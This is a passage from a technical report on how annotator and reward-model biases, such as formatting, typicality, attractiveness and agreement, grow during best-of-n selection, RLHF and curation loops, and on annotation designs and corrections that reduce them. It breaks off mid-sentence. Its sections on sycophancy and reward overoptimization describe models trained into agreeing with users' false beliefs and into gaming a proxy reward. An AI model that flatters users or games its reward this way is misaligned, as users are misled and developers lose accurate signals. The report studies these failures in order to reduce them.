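A developer can also leave the generator unchanged, produce n outputs for each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. If the outputs differ only in style and each has a 10% chance of being formatted, a formatted output scores highest whenever the n outputs include at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 19% for two outputs, 81% for 16 and 99.9% for 64.

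A bonus of any size, even 0.01, would give the same 81%, because selection uses only the order of the scores. A bias too weak to show up in annotators' choices could therefore determine which output users see.

Selection amplifies the formatting bias much less when responses also differ in content. Suppose content scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and formatting still adds 0.4. The best of 16 responses is then formatted only about 18% of the time, because good content usually outweighs the bonus. Picking the best of 16 also optimizes much less strongly than using a β of 0.1, which in theory would require content ten standard deviations above average, far better than any real generator can write.

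Selection can also produce training data. Yuan and colleagues trained their inpainting generators on the best and worst of 16 pictures, as ranked by a reward model. If only style differed and 10% of pictures had the favored style, 81% of these training pairs would have a winner with that style and a loser without it. In the other 19%, the two pictures would not differ in style. The pairs would therefore look as if annotators always chose that style, even if real annotators chose it only 51% of the time.

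### How typical text becomes more typical

Zhang and colleagues apply the KL solution to the preference for typical text. In their formula, the reward is an answer's usefulness, u, plus α × ln(p), where p is the base model's probability for the answer. If training starts from that base model, p is also the starting probability. Substituting this reward into the solution gives

new probability ∝ p × exp((u + α ln p)/β) = p^(1 + α/β) × exp(u/β)

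Because exp((α/β) ln p) equals p^(α/β), a preference for typical text raises the starting distribution to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

Suppose a generator initially tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With no typicality bias, α is zero and optimization doesn't change the split. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the probabilities become proportional to 0.36 and 0.16, so the first joke's share rises to 69%. A power of 5 raises it to 88%, and a power of 10 to 98%.

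The α of 0.57 estimated from HelpSteer can't go directly into this formula because it is a per-token figure. With β = 0.1, it would give a power of 6.7 and raise the first joke's share to 94%. The equivalent for 100-token answers, 0.0057, gives a power of 1.057 and a share of 60.6%, a barely noticeable change. β would also have to be on the same scale as the helpfulness comparisons used to estimate α.

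Trained models concentrate on a few answers, a problem known as mode collapse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same one each time. A model asked to name a US state said California 95% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues also cite research that attributes the problem to other causes, including earlier training on example answers and the tendency of KL-penalized training to amplify majority tastes. Their derivation explains how typicality bias could contribute to mode collapse, but not how much it does.

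### When annotators prefer agreement

Sycophancy can grow in the same way, though it isn't a matter of style. Shapira and colleagues study how this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. They use β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so the formulas below are converted to this report's notation.

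Let a be the share of answers to a prompt that agree with the false belief before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ the average among answers that correct the user. The share that agrees then changes by

a(1 − a) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is already confident in the truth, a(1 − a) is close to zero and the effect almost disappears. Under strong pressure, however, a behavior has to be extremely rare at the start for the increase to stay small. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.4 raises a behavior from 1% of outputs to 36%.

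When optimization pressure is weak, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward to the annotators. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they calculate the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that annotators choose the agreeing answer, and then average over all pairs. If the reward model reproduces the annotators' choice probabilities exactly, this average equals the difference in reward. If it doesn't, agreement is still guaranteed to grow when the average is large enough relative to the model's errors.

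Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when their average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose annotators prefer nine in ten agreeing answers to any correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Very weak training would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic. Stronger training, at β = 0.1, nearly eliminates the absurd answers and raises the odds of agreement about 52-fold. Testing a reward model with weak training could therefore suggest the opposite of what strong training would do.

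Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so corrections scored higher on most prompts.

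They next used a different language model to generate answers and had the reward model pick the best of n. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This follows roughly from the mathematics, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. More usefully, a preference measured on one language model's answers predicted what happened with another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

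The agreeing and correcting answers also differed in tone. For the agreeing answers, the model was instructed not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made them sound more confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues accept that the reward models may have favored this style rather than agreement itself, so some of the sycophancy could be a side effect of the preference for confident answers. They also did not control for length.

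### How pictures drift

The growth is easy to see in images. Mannering and colleagues gave three image generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to guide adjustments to each image's starting noise. They made 5,000 images with each generator and estimated each face's attractiveness, from 0 to 1, using a network trained on attractiveness labels for real photographs.

After 20 steps of guidance, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 should reward pictures that match the prompt, but its score for PixArt-α's pictures rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even as they matched the prompt less.

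Mannering and colleagues then ran 50 steps on 300 faces from PixArt-α, a third of them with the same prompt and the rest with prompts for "a face" or "an attractive face". The faces became more attractive with all three prompts. According to an automatic classifier, 61 changed from male to female and only three from female to male. Most stayed in the same age group, but nearly all of those that changed looked younger.

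In Cai and colleagues' audit, HPSv2.1 scored women only 0.10 standard deviations higher than men. That small skew could have grown into the 61-to-3 split, but the preference for attractive faces could also have produced the split, since raters tend to find women more attractive than men. The two audits used different pictures, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

Training the generator had similar effects. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1's scores and a smaller face generator on PickScore's. Predicted attractiveness tended to rise in both over three rounds of training. They also compared 1,000 of the face generator's pictures from before and after training, made from the same random starting noise. The faces became younger and more female, and many that the classifier had labeled non-white became white.

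These figures depend on the network that estimated attractiveness, which agreed with human labels on 81% of test photographs when classifying faces as attractive or unattractive. Training also removed visible flaws from the pictures, which may have raised the network's estimates, but cleaner rendering can't easily explain a change of gender.

Color and subject matter can drift too. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. Training with HPSv2 generally made its pictures more colorful and less photorealistic. When they used the LAION aesthetic scorer instead, the pictures improved at first, then became nearly identical to one another. More recently, BrushNet also produced unnaturally vivid pictures after training with HPSv2.

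In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) optimized Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against a new reward model trained on about 800,000 comparisons from HPSv3's dataset. Late in training, at step 780, the generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned. It also drifted toward an anime or illustrated style when the prompt didn't ask for realism. Liu and colleagues noticed that the reward model tended to score pictures with people in them higher, which would explain the first change. A check for vivid color or attractive faces could miss an unrequested person, so developers also have to look for biases they didn't expect.

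### Why ratings can fall while the reward rises

The problem described so far can occur even if the reward model reproduces its annotators' preferences perfectly. Too much formatting then makes outputs monotonous, but annotators would still tend to choose each output. A different problem arises when optimization produces outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. Annotators never compared such outputs, so the model's scores for them are extrapolations.

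The inverted U for chroma shows how this can go wrong. Suppose people's liking for a picture is −(k − 1.2)², where k is the chroma multiplier, so they like 1.2 best. If the training pictures range only from 0.8 to 1.1, liking rises steadily with chroma across the data, from −0.16 to −0.01. A reward model that learned a straight line through those two endpoints would add 0.5 for each unit of chroma. At a multiplier of 1.8, it would predict a liking of +0.34, but the true value is −0.36, worse than for the dullest picture in the data. Optimizing the generator for this reward would first improve the pictures and then make them worse, while the reward kept rising.

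These numbers are made up, and a neural network needn't extrapolate in a straight line. It could also have learned the downturn if its training data included enough garish pictures. But in general, annotators' choices constrain the scores only for outputs like those they compared.

Ordinary errors in the scores add to the problem. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and selection favors both. If quality and error vary equally and independently, the best of 16 outputs scores about 2.5 points above average, but only 1.25 of those points are real quality. In this simple case, the selected output's quality still rises as n grows, but by less than its score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring outputs, as in the chroma example.

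Researchers call this reward overoptimization. In the classic 2022 study, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized language models for the smaller models' scores, the large model's scores for their outputs rose at first and then fell.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in image inpainting. They trained generators on image pairs selected by HPSv2 and increased either the number of candidate images per prompt or the amount of training. Scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic scorer improved in both cases, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. GPT-4 is also an automatic evaluator, so people might have agreed with either its ratings or the other scores. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the public reward models share some biases. If so, a developer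 who uses one reward model to check a generator trained with another could miss the effects of those biases.

Liu and colleagues monitored training with PickScore, a reward model they did not optimize against. PickScore at first rose along with the optimized score. Later it leveled off or fell, while the optimized score fluctuated or reached a plateau. A drop in PickScore was therefore a clearer warning than a sharp rise in the optimized score. However, PickScore might not have revealed drift toward features that it also scores highly.

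A stronger KL penalty helps by keeping outputs closer to those the generator started with. Liu and colleagues report that KL constraints and other safeguards stabilized training and delayed the unwanted changes. But the penalty applies to every change, so it also slows the improvements the developer wants. It limits the reward model's extrapolation only if that model's training data covered the generator's starting outputs, which may not be true if the data came from older generators.

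### When selected outputs become training data

A bias can also grow over several generations of models, even without a reward model. People often post or save the best of several AI outputs, and developers may later train models on them. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarizes earlier research by Ferbach and colleagues on a single model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs that people have selected. The model's outputs gradually move toward those with the highest expected reward.

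Suppose people always see two equally good outputs and choose the formatted one 60% of the time when the styles differ. If the model formats a share p of its outputs, the share among the chosen ones is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = 1.2p − 0.2p²

The first term covers pairs in which both outputs are formatted, and the second covers mixed pairs. The first round raises the share of formatted outputs from 10% to 11.8%, a change hardly anyone would notice. If each new model reproduces the share in its training data, that share reaches 43% after ten rounds and 85% after 20. People's taste stays the same throughout, and no single round has a large effect.

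Fresh human data can limit this growth. If half of the training data in each round is human writing that is formatted 10% of the time, the formatted share levels off at about 12%. Zhang, Wei and Zhang prove that, under standard assumptions about the models and their training, such a system settles at a stable point if every round includes enough real data.

The paper focuses mainly on models that train on one another's outputs, where more human selection can reduce the quality people want. In its example, a captioning model and an image model learn from each other. Human selection changes the captions by +1 on the wanted quality and by −1 on a second quality. The exchange between the models carries the second change back into the first, multiplied by 1.5, so the net change in the wanted quality is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5.

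This example shows how a reversal could happen, but with these numbers the system would never settle. Each exchange between the two models would magnify one pattern of change by about 1.6, so the captions and images would swing further apart instead of reaching the point where the −0.5 applies. The simulations by Zhang, Wei and Zhang are better evidence. More human selection for one simulated model improved both models by their users' standards when the link between them was weak, but when the link was strong, it improved that model and made the other worse.

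Models can influence each other in this way even when their users have opposite tastes. Another of the paper's experiments simulates the choices of two image generators' users, one group preferring warm colors and the other cool ones, and the generators train on each other's selected pictures. A developer in that position could collect careful choices from its own users and still train on pictures that reflect another group's taste in color.

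## Which annotation designs reduce these biases?

If annotators cause part of a bias, developers can try to prevent it by changing what they ask, how they display the outputs or whom they hire. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning annotators to different designs, training a reward model on each set of choices and comparing the models' style bonuses. Nobody seems to have done this. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because there has been little research on the effects of small changes.

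| Design | Evidence on annotators' style bias | Evidence on reward models' style bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about fidelity instead of taste | One experiment with faces | Comparisons of models that also differ in other ways |
| Rate each quality separately | Indirect | Comparisons of models that also differ in other ways |
| Show outputs one at a time | Experiments with drawings, mixed results for text | None known |
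| Match or randomize style | One experiment that reversed length | One experiment with artificial labels |
| Give annotators more time or training | A nonsignificant trend with faces | None known |
| Keep only pairs with high agreement | None known | None known |

### Asking a narrower question

Annotators who are asked which picture they prefer can answer with their overall liking, and an attractive face is a fair reason to like a picture. A question about fidelity gives them a more specific criterion. When Mannering and colleagues asked for rankings by fidelity instead of aesthetic preference, attractive faces had less influence but still had some. We would expect some influence to remain if people don't notice the halo effect.

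Experiments with a simple game suggest that wording can have a large effect on annotators' choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants to steer a vehicle across a grid. Participants lost a point for each move, earned one for each coin, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. One route can earn more points while the other shows better decisions, such as heading straight for the goal. Since everyone had learned the scoring rules, the researchers could calculate which route was better by each standard.

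The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly toward the route with more points (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had a small, nonsignificant effect in the intended direction. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, one question significantly moved choices toward a standard it was not designed to favor, so developers need to check what a new instruction changes.

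Each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests counted every choice as a separate observation, so the p-values probably make the effects look more certain than they are. The routes also had no stylistic features that could distract participants. Still, the small effects are consistent with the result for faces.

Annotators may also read the same word differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding. Developers have to find out how annotators interpret the instruction.

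Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but a narrower question collects less information. Labels for fidelity don't show which pictures people enjoy, which the developer of a poster generator may want to know.

### Rating each quality separately

With separate ratings for fidelity and appeal, an annotator can record that a picture is beautiful but wrong, and the developer can decide how much each quality should count. This works only if a picture's appeal doesn't influence its fidelity rating. Suppose a halo effect makes each fidelity rating equal to true fidelity plus 0.3 times appeal. A reward model trained only on the fidelity ratings will still add 0.3 for every point of appeal.

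Some evidence suggests that annotators' judgment of one quality affects their ratings of others. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers whose only flaw was irrelevance. In HelpSteer, ratings of correctness and helpfulness mostly rose and fell together, but this may only mean that correct answers are more helpful. MPS's annotators rated several qualities separately, yet the MPS model still favors attractive faces. The separate ratings may be less biased than the model if its scores mainly reflect the overall rating that annotators also gave.

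Developers could look for a halo effect by having different people rate each quality. Suppose that, after correcting for noise in the ratings, appeal and fidelity correlate at 0.7 when the same person rates both and at 0.4 when different people do. The extra 0.3 would suggest that a person's rating of one quality influences their rating of the other. The true halo effect could be larger, because an appealing picture may raise everyone's fidelity ratings, which would also raise the correlation between different people's ratings.

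Annotators can agree strongly when the question is narrow. Fang and colleagues had three trained annotators judge each picture in their human-rated test set on qualities such as sharpness, lighting, saturation and overall color realism. Their ratings had an average rank correlation above 0.85. This is good evidence that people can judge color realism consistently, although the annotators may have learned the same rule of thumb in training. The agreement also doesn't rule out a halo effect, since an appealing picture can influence all three annotators in the same way.

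The rating scale itself can also be biased, so that even annotators who follow it perfectly produce biased labels. VisionReward, another image reward model, combines ratings of qualities such as lighting, color and detail into an overall score. Guo and colleagues argue that it gives too much weight to brightness, positive mood and a prominent subject, so it may penalize a picture that is deliberately gloomy or abstract. ImageReward's fidelity scale has a similar problem, because its top mark requires a beautiful picture.

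Detailed judgments also cost more. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two translations side by side costs about a third less than marking their individual errors. At that ratio, the same budget would pay for about 50% more rankings than detailed judgments.

### Showing outputs together or one at a time

Annotators might favor easy-to-process outputs less if they judged each output alone (separate evaluation) instead of judging several together (joint evaluation). Forster and colleagues found that people liked clear drawings more only if they had also seen noisy ones. But annotators who judge outputs one at a time can still compare each with earlier ones. To prevent this, a developer would have to show each annotator only one style, such as only formatted answers.

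*SAM Audio* (2025), which introduced a model for separating sounds, provides direct evidence that annotators judge outputs relative to each other. Its evaluators scored two outputs side by side and then said which they preferred. An output got a lower score when it appeared next to a better one. These outputs differed in quality, but a difference in vividness or polish could plausibly have the same effect.

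For text, annotators' judgments often depend on whether they rate answers or compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared the same answers in pairs, choosing one or calling them equal. The ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, including cases where two answers had the same rating but people preferred one. Tied ratings were probably common, because about 80% of the ratings were above 4. The answers in the inconsistent pairs tended to be close in perceived quality.

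Disagreements between single ratings and pairwise comparisons give little evidence that single ratings reduce stylistic bias. From reading examples, Bansal and colleagues concluded that annotators gave denser answers higher ratings when they saw each answer alone, but preferred the more accurate answer when they compared a pair. Seeing both answers may have made the errors easier to spot. Length had no clear effect in either format, but answers were capped at 128 tokens, so the study did not test long ones.

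Single ratings are also noisy. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability on a scale where 0 means that ratings carry no consistent information about which answers are better and 1 means perfect agreement. One person's rating of a written answer had a reliability of only 0.24. Averaging k ratings raises a single-rating reliability of r to

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.24 and nine people, this gives 0.74, which matches their result. Participants took an average of 79 seconds per pair and earned $12 an hour, so nine ratings of one pair cost about $2.40 in wages. Nine ratings for each of 100,000 pairs would cost about $240,000.

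Comparisons tend to be more reliable than individual ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), art experts agreed more when they compared pictures than when they scored them individually. The improvement was smallest for coloration and among the largest for overall quality, perhaps because the criteria for color were clearer. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons more reliable, but its eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing than at rating.

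Evaluators can score outputs and compare them at the same time. In *SAM Audio*, scoring outputs side by side rather than separately reduced the uncertainty in differences between models by up to about 20%, but each pair took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a simple comparison.

In *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of models that generate video with sound, annotators compare two videos to decide which voice sounds more natural, but they rate the spelling of on-screen text one video at a time. If both videos contain gibberish, a comparison would produce a tie, whereas separate ratings show that both failed. It makes sense to collect training data for reward models the same way, with comparisons for appeal and individual checks for factual errors or extra fingers. This should keep an attractive output from winning on correctness when both are wrong, but it has not been tested.

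### Matching or randomizing style

Annotators can't reward length when both answers are equally long. If matching is impractical, developers can vary length independently of quality and measure its effect. Suppose a better answer wins 80% of comparisons when it is longer than its rival and 60% when it is shorter. If quality and length simply add up in the Bradley–Terry formula, then

quality + length = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

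quality − length = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

Quality therefore contributes 0.90 and length 0.49. If the better answer had always been longer, the developer would have seen only the 80% and could have attributed all of it to quality.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried something similar with outputs written to specified levels of quality, where the better ones were usually longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse output to reverse which of the two was longer, and returning annotators judged the new pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the better outputs' original advantage over chance. They don't call all of this bias, because length and quality may be linked. Making a weak answer longer may also make it better.

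Using pairs of equal length prevents annotators from passing on their taste for length, but it doesn't train a reward model to ignore length. A preference for length that came from the pretrained network could survive, since nothing in the labels contradicts it. To train the model to ignore style, a developer also needs pairs with the same content and different styles, labeled as ties or with each style winning half the time.

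In Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment, a few hundred one-sided pairs were enough to make a reward model usually favor bold text, which suggests that matched pairs could have a strong effect. But the researchers assigned the labels themselves to create a bias, so the experiment doesn't show that human judgments of matched pairs would remove one.

Developers can also randomize the order of the outputs, which adds almost no work. Broukhim and colleagues found that participants rated the second answer they saw about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. A generator whose answers always came second would gain an advantage unrelated to their content.

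Close matching has drawbacks. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports that people's choices become inconsistent when two outputs are very similar. Matched pairs therefore need more judgments, and annotators should be able to declare a tie. Automatic rewriting can also change the content along with the style. Lambert reports that preference data works best when it comes from recent versions of the model in training, but an edited answer may be unlike anything that model would write.

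### Time, training and fatigue

Annotators who work quickly are more likely to rely on their first impressions, so giving them more time should reduce bias. In Mannering and colleagues' survey, slower participants tended to favor attractive faces less, but the trend was not significant. Participants also chose their own pace, so careful people may have been both slower and less biased. Randomly assigning a minimum viewing time would help test whether the extra time itself reduces bias.

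Writing something before choosing might slow annotators down and direct their attention. ImageReward's annotators described each image and rated its quality before ranking the set. Mannering and colleagues suggest this process may help explain ImageReward's weaker attractiveness bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues' panel had to explain most of its choices in writing and generally rejected padding and jargon. Neither project had a comparison group that skipped the writing, so the evidence is only suggestive. Requiring explanations could also encourage annotators to choose whatever is easiest to justify.

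Training had a larger effect than wording in the grid game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants to calculate one of the two standards, gave them practice with feedback and had them compare 50 pairs of routes. Their choices moved toward the standard they had learned (p < 0.01 for both). Other participants had to apply their training to a new game. Those who had learned to add up points still did so, but the choices of those who had learned to judge decisions did not move toward that standard. This second group also reported more trouble concentrating, which suggests that a complicated rule can exhaust people before they start annotating.

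Better compliance did not always produce a better reward model. People who had learned to add up points followed that rule well, but a model trained on their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the rule, since counting points within a short route may not provide enough information to recover the goals of the whole game. Similarly, annotators could apply a narrow fidelity checklist perfectly and still miss something important.

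Developers may get some of the benefit of training annotators by showing them the relevant facts. In another of the game experiments, participants saw each route's points or a measure of its decision quality. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices agreed with it more often. *AVGen-Bench* similarly shows annotators the words a video's characters are supposed to speak, so that they can check them. For a text answer, developers might show a list of verified facts.

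Expert annotators are a less certain remedy. Professional annotators who could look things up showed little preference for longer Chinese answers, but Wood and colleagues found no significant evidence that knowledge made readers less susceptible to the effect of length. Experts also have their own tastes, and art students and professional writers may dislike a conventional look or familiar phrasing that most users enjoy.

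Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since they may favor answers that agree with them. Separating the two jobs could reduce sycophancy, but the prompt's writer knows best what it was meant to produce. PickScore was trained on people's judgments of pictures made from their own prompts, and it did best of five image reward models when users wanted an ugly picture.

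The direct evidence on fatigue is reassuring but limited to short sessions. Broukhim and colleagues' participants worked faster as they went through 20 pairs, yet their average ratings stayed stable. At 79 seconds per pair, the text sessions lasted about 26 minutes, so they provide little evidence about the end of an eight-hour day. Participants could also have relied more on style over time without changing the averages, if this raised some ratings and lowered others.

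In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that the strain of reading distressing material for weeks may lead annotators to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no data from annotators to test this, but they outline an audit and make predictions, including that the preference should increase with an annotator's exposure to such material. Testing this prediction requires work histories that companies rarely publish and a way to separate the effects of exposure from those of changes in the tasks.

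Their calculations show why a large workforce would not solve the problem. Suppose strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer from 50% to 65% in those cases. The overall rate becomes 53%, and a reward model that reproduces it gives comforting answers a bonus of 0.12. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but wouldn't bring it back to 50%.

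Shared conditions also make the votes less informative than their number suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent annotators is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 48

The margin of error is then about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 independent votes. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it among annotators for reward models.

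Breaks, rotation between tasks and fewer distressing items would be sensible for the annotators' sake, but they reduce output and make schedules harder to manage. According to Lambert, even a small preference-data contract costs about $500,000 and typically delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers can use the first batches to find problems with the instructions, though they may have to discard much of that data.

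### Filtering for agreement can backfire

Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data. Annotators for HPSv3 first had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Then 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that their data is more reliable, but annotators would also agree more often if the pictures in each pair differed more.

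The entry test probably selected people for their taste as well as their care. Someone who agrees with the artists on 90% of all possible pairs would pass about 96% of the time, while an equally careful person who agrees on 70% would pass only 24% of the time. The artists agreed with one another about 80% of the time. The annotators were also fairly young, with 89% between 18 and 40.

Guo and colleagues object that discarding pairs on which people disagree removes the cases where unconventional tastes would appear. If 60% of annotators prefer a vivid version of a picture and 40% a muted one, the filter will usually discard the pair, and the reward model won't learn that a large minority likes muted color. Their argument doesn't prove that the filter caused HPSv3's preference for cheerful, clean pictures, since no published version of the model was trained on the same pairs without the filter.

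Filtering can't remove a bias that nearly all annotators share. Suppose each annotator chooses the formatted version of an equally good answer 60% of the time, their votes are independent, and the developer combines them into a single winner for each pair.

| How the developer chooses the winner | Pairs kept | Formatted version wins | Formatting bonus a reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
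| Majority of 9 votes | 100% | 73% | 1.01 |
| Majority of 19 votes | 100% | 81% | 1.48 |
| At least 8 of 9 votes agree | 7% | 95% | 2.92 |

The annotators have the same mild preference in every row, but more votes and stricter filtering make it look nearly certain. Training on the individual votes would keep the bonus at 0.41, regardless of how many votes were collected.

A content advantage of the same size would grow by the same amount, so formatting doesn't necessarily gain influence relative to content. But a larger gap has more effect when a developer optimizes a generator without rescaling the scores. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 1.01 multiplies the odds of formatting by more than 20,000, compared with about 55 for the original bonus of 0.4.

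Annotators can agree strongly and still be wrong. One of Ma and colleagues' sample pairs set a real photograph against a picture from Stable Diffusion 3. Their summary lists nearly all 19 annotators as having mistaken the photograph for the synthetic image, and the pair's confidence score was 0.95. But the instructions asked annotators which picture they preferred, so they may have liked the generated one better. If so, their agreement reflects the picture's appeal and shouldn't be treated as evidence of fidelity.

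Filtering out inconsistent annotators has similar limits. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings from data on harmful content. This reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Without a correct answer for each prompt, these changes don't show that the remaining annotators were more accurate.

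Keeping only the judgments that annotators feel confident about could give extra weight to outputs that are easy to process. In Forster and colleagues' experiment, people felt more certain of how much they liked a drawing when it stayed on the screen longer.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording questions and randomizing the order to find unreliable judgments. An annotator who always chooses the more attractively formatted answer could still pass these checks. To detect that bias, a developer could repeat a comparison with the styles swapped, so that the answer with bullet points becomes plain prose and the other answer gets bullet points. An annotator who chooses the bulleted answer both times has shown a preference for formatting, which repeating the original pair would not reveal.

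## Can the bias be removed after the labels are collected?

Developers often discover a stylistic bias after they have trained the reward model, when they can't afford to repeat the annotation. They can still adjust the model's scores, retrain it on extra pairs, edit its internal activity or average it with other reward models. These corrections can also reduce a bias that didn't come from the annotators.

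### Subtracting a feature from the score

Mannering and colleagues took the view that attractiveness should affect a picture's score only if the prompt asks for it. They replaced each score S with

adjusted score = S + b₀A + b₁

where A is the face's attractiveness, as predicted by a network. They chose b₀ and b₁ to minimize

squared change in the scores + λ × I(A; adjusted score)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps predict its score. It is zero if the two are independent. The first term keeps the scores close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

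For each of five generators, they fitted the adjustment on 1,000 pictures and tested it on 9,000 others. For HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09, which implies that the adjustment removed about three-quarters of the trend. Across all combinations of reward model and generator, the correlations after adjustment ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

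This wouldn't correct a leaderboard. Mutual information doesn't change when every score moves by the same amount, so the best b₁ leaves each generator's average score unchanged. A generator that makes prettier faces would therefore keep its lead. To remove that lead, the researchers would have to fit one adjustment to pictures from all the generators together.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length with a curve instead of a straight line. It estimates the typical score of answers of similar length and subtracts the part that depends on length. This raised performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models.

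The method treats the whole trend as bias, but longer answers may score higher partly because they are better. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, applied it to the reward model FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better answer had the plainer style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction mostly replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias toward plain ones.

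The strength of a correction can also determine whether training makes a language model's answers shorter or longer. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), training on the uncorrected score shortened answers by 35%, while training on the fully corrected score lengthened them by 34%, until they reached the length limit.

### Retraining on new pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on counterfactual pairs, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. They started with pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. The original winner is still labeled the better answer, which teaches the reward model that jargon doesn't make up for a worse answer. The researchers also mixed in ordinary comparisons from a public chatbot website to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

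The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original models had not favored either feature more often than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the new pairs, which teaches a reward model to penalize lists, for example, even if people like them.

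Developers can remove pairs instead of adding them. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes length balancing. For example, if the preferred response is 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it is 20 tokens shorter, the developer discards some of the pairs where it is longer until the two counts match. On one dataset, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length after balancing.

Changing the training objective may not be enough either. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468. That was the best result among the methods it compared, but length still accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%.

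### Editing the reward model's internal activity

A typical scalar reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in these numbers that represents a bias. For length, they average h over padded correct answers and over concise ones, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p, which they remove from every new answer:

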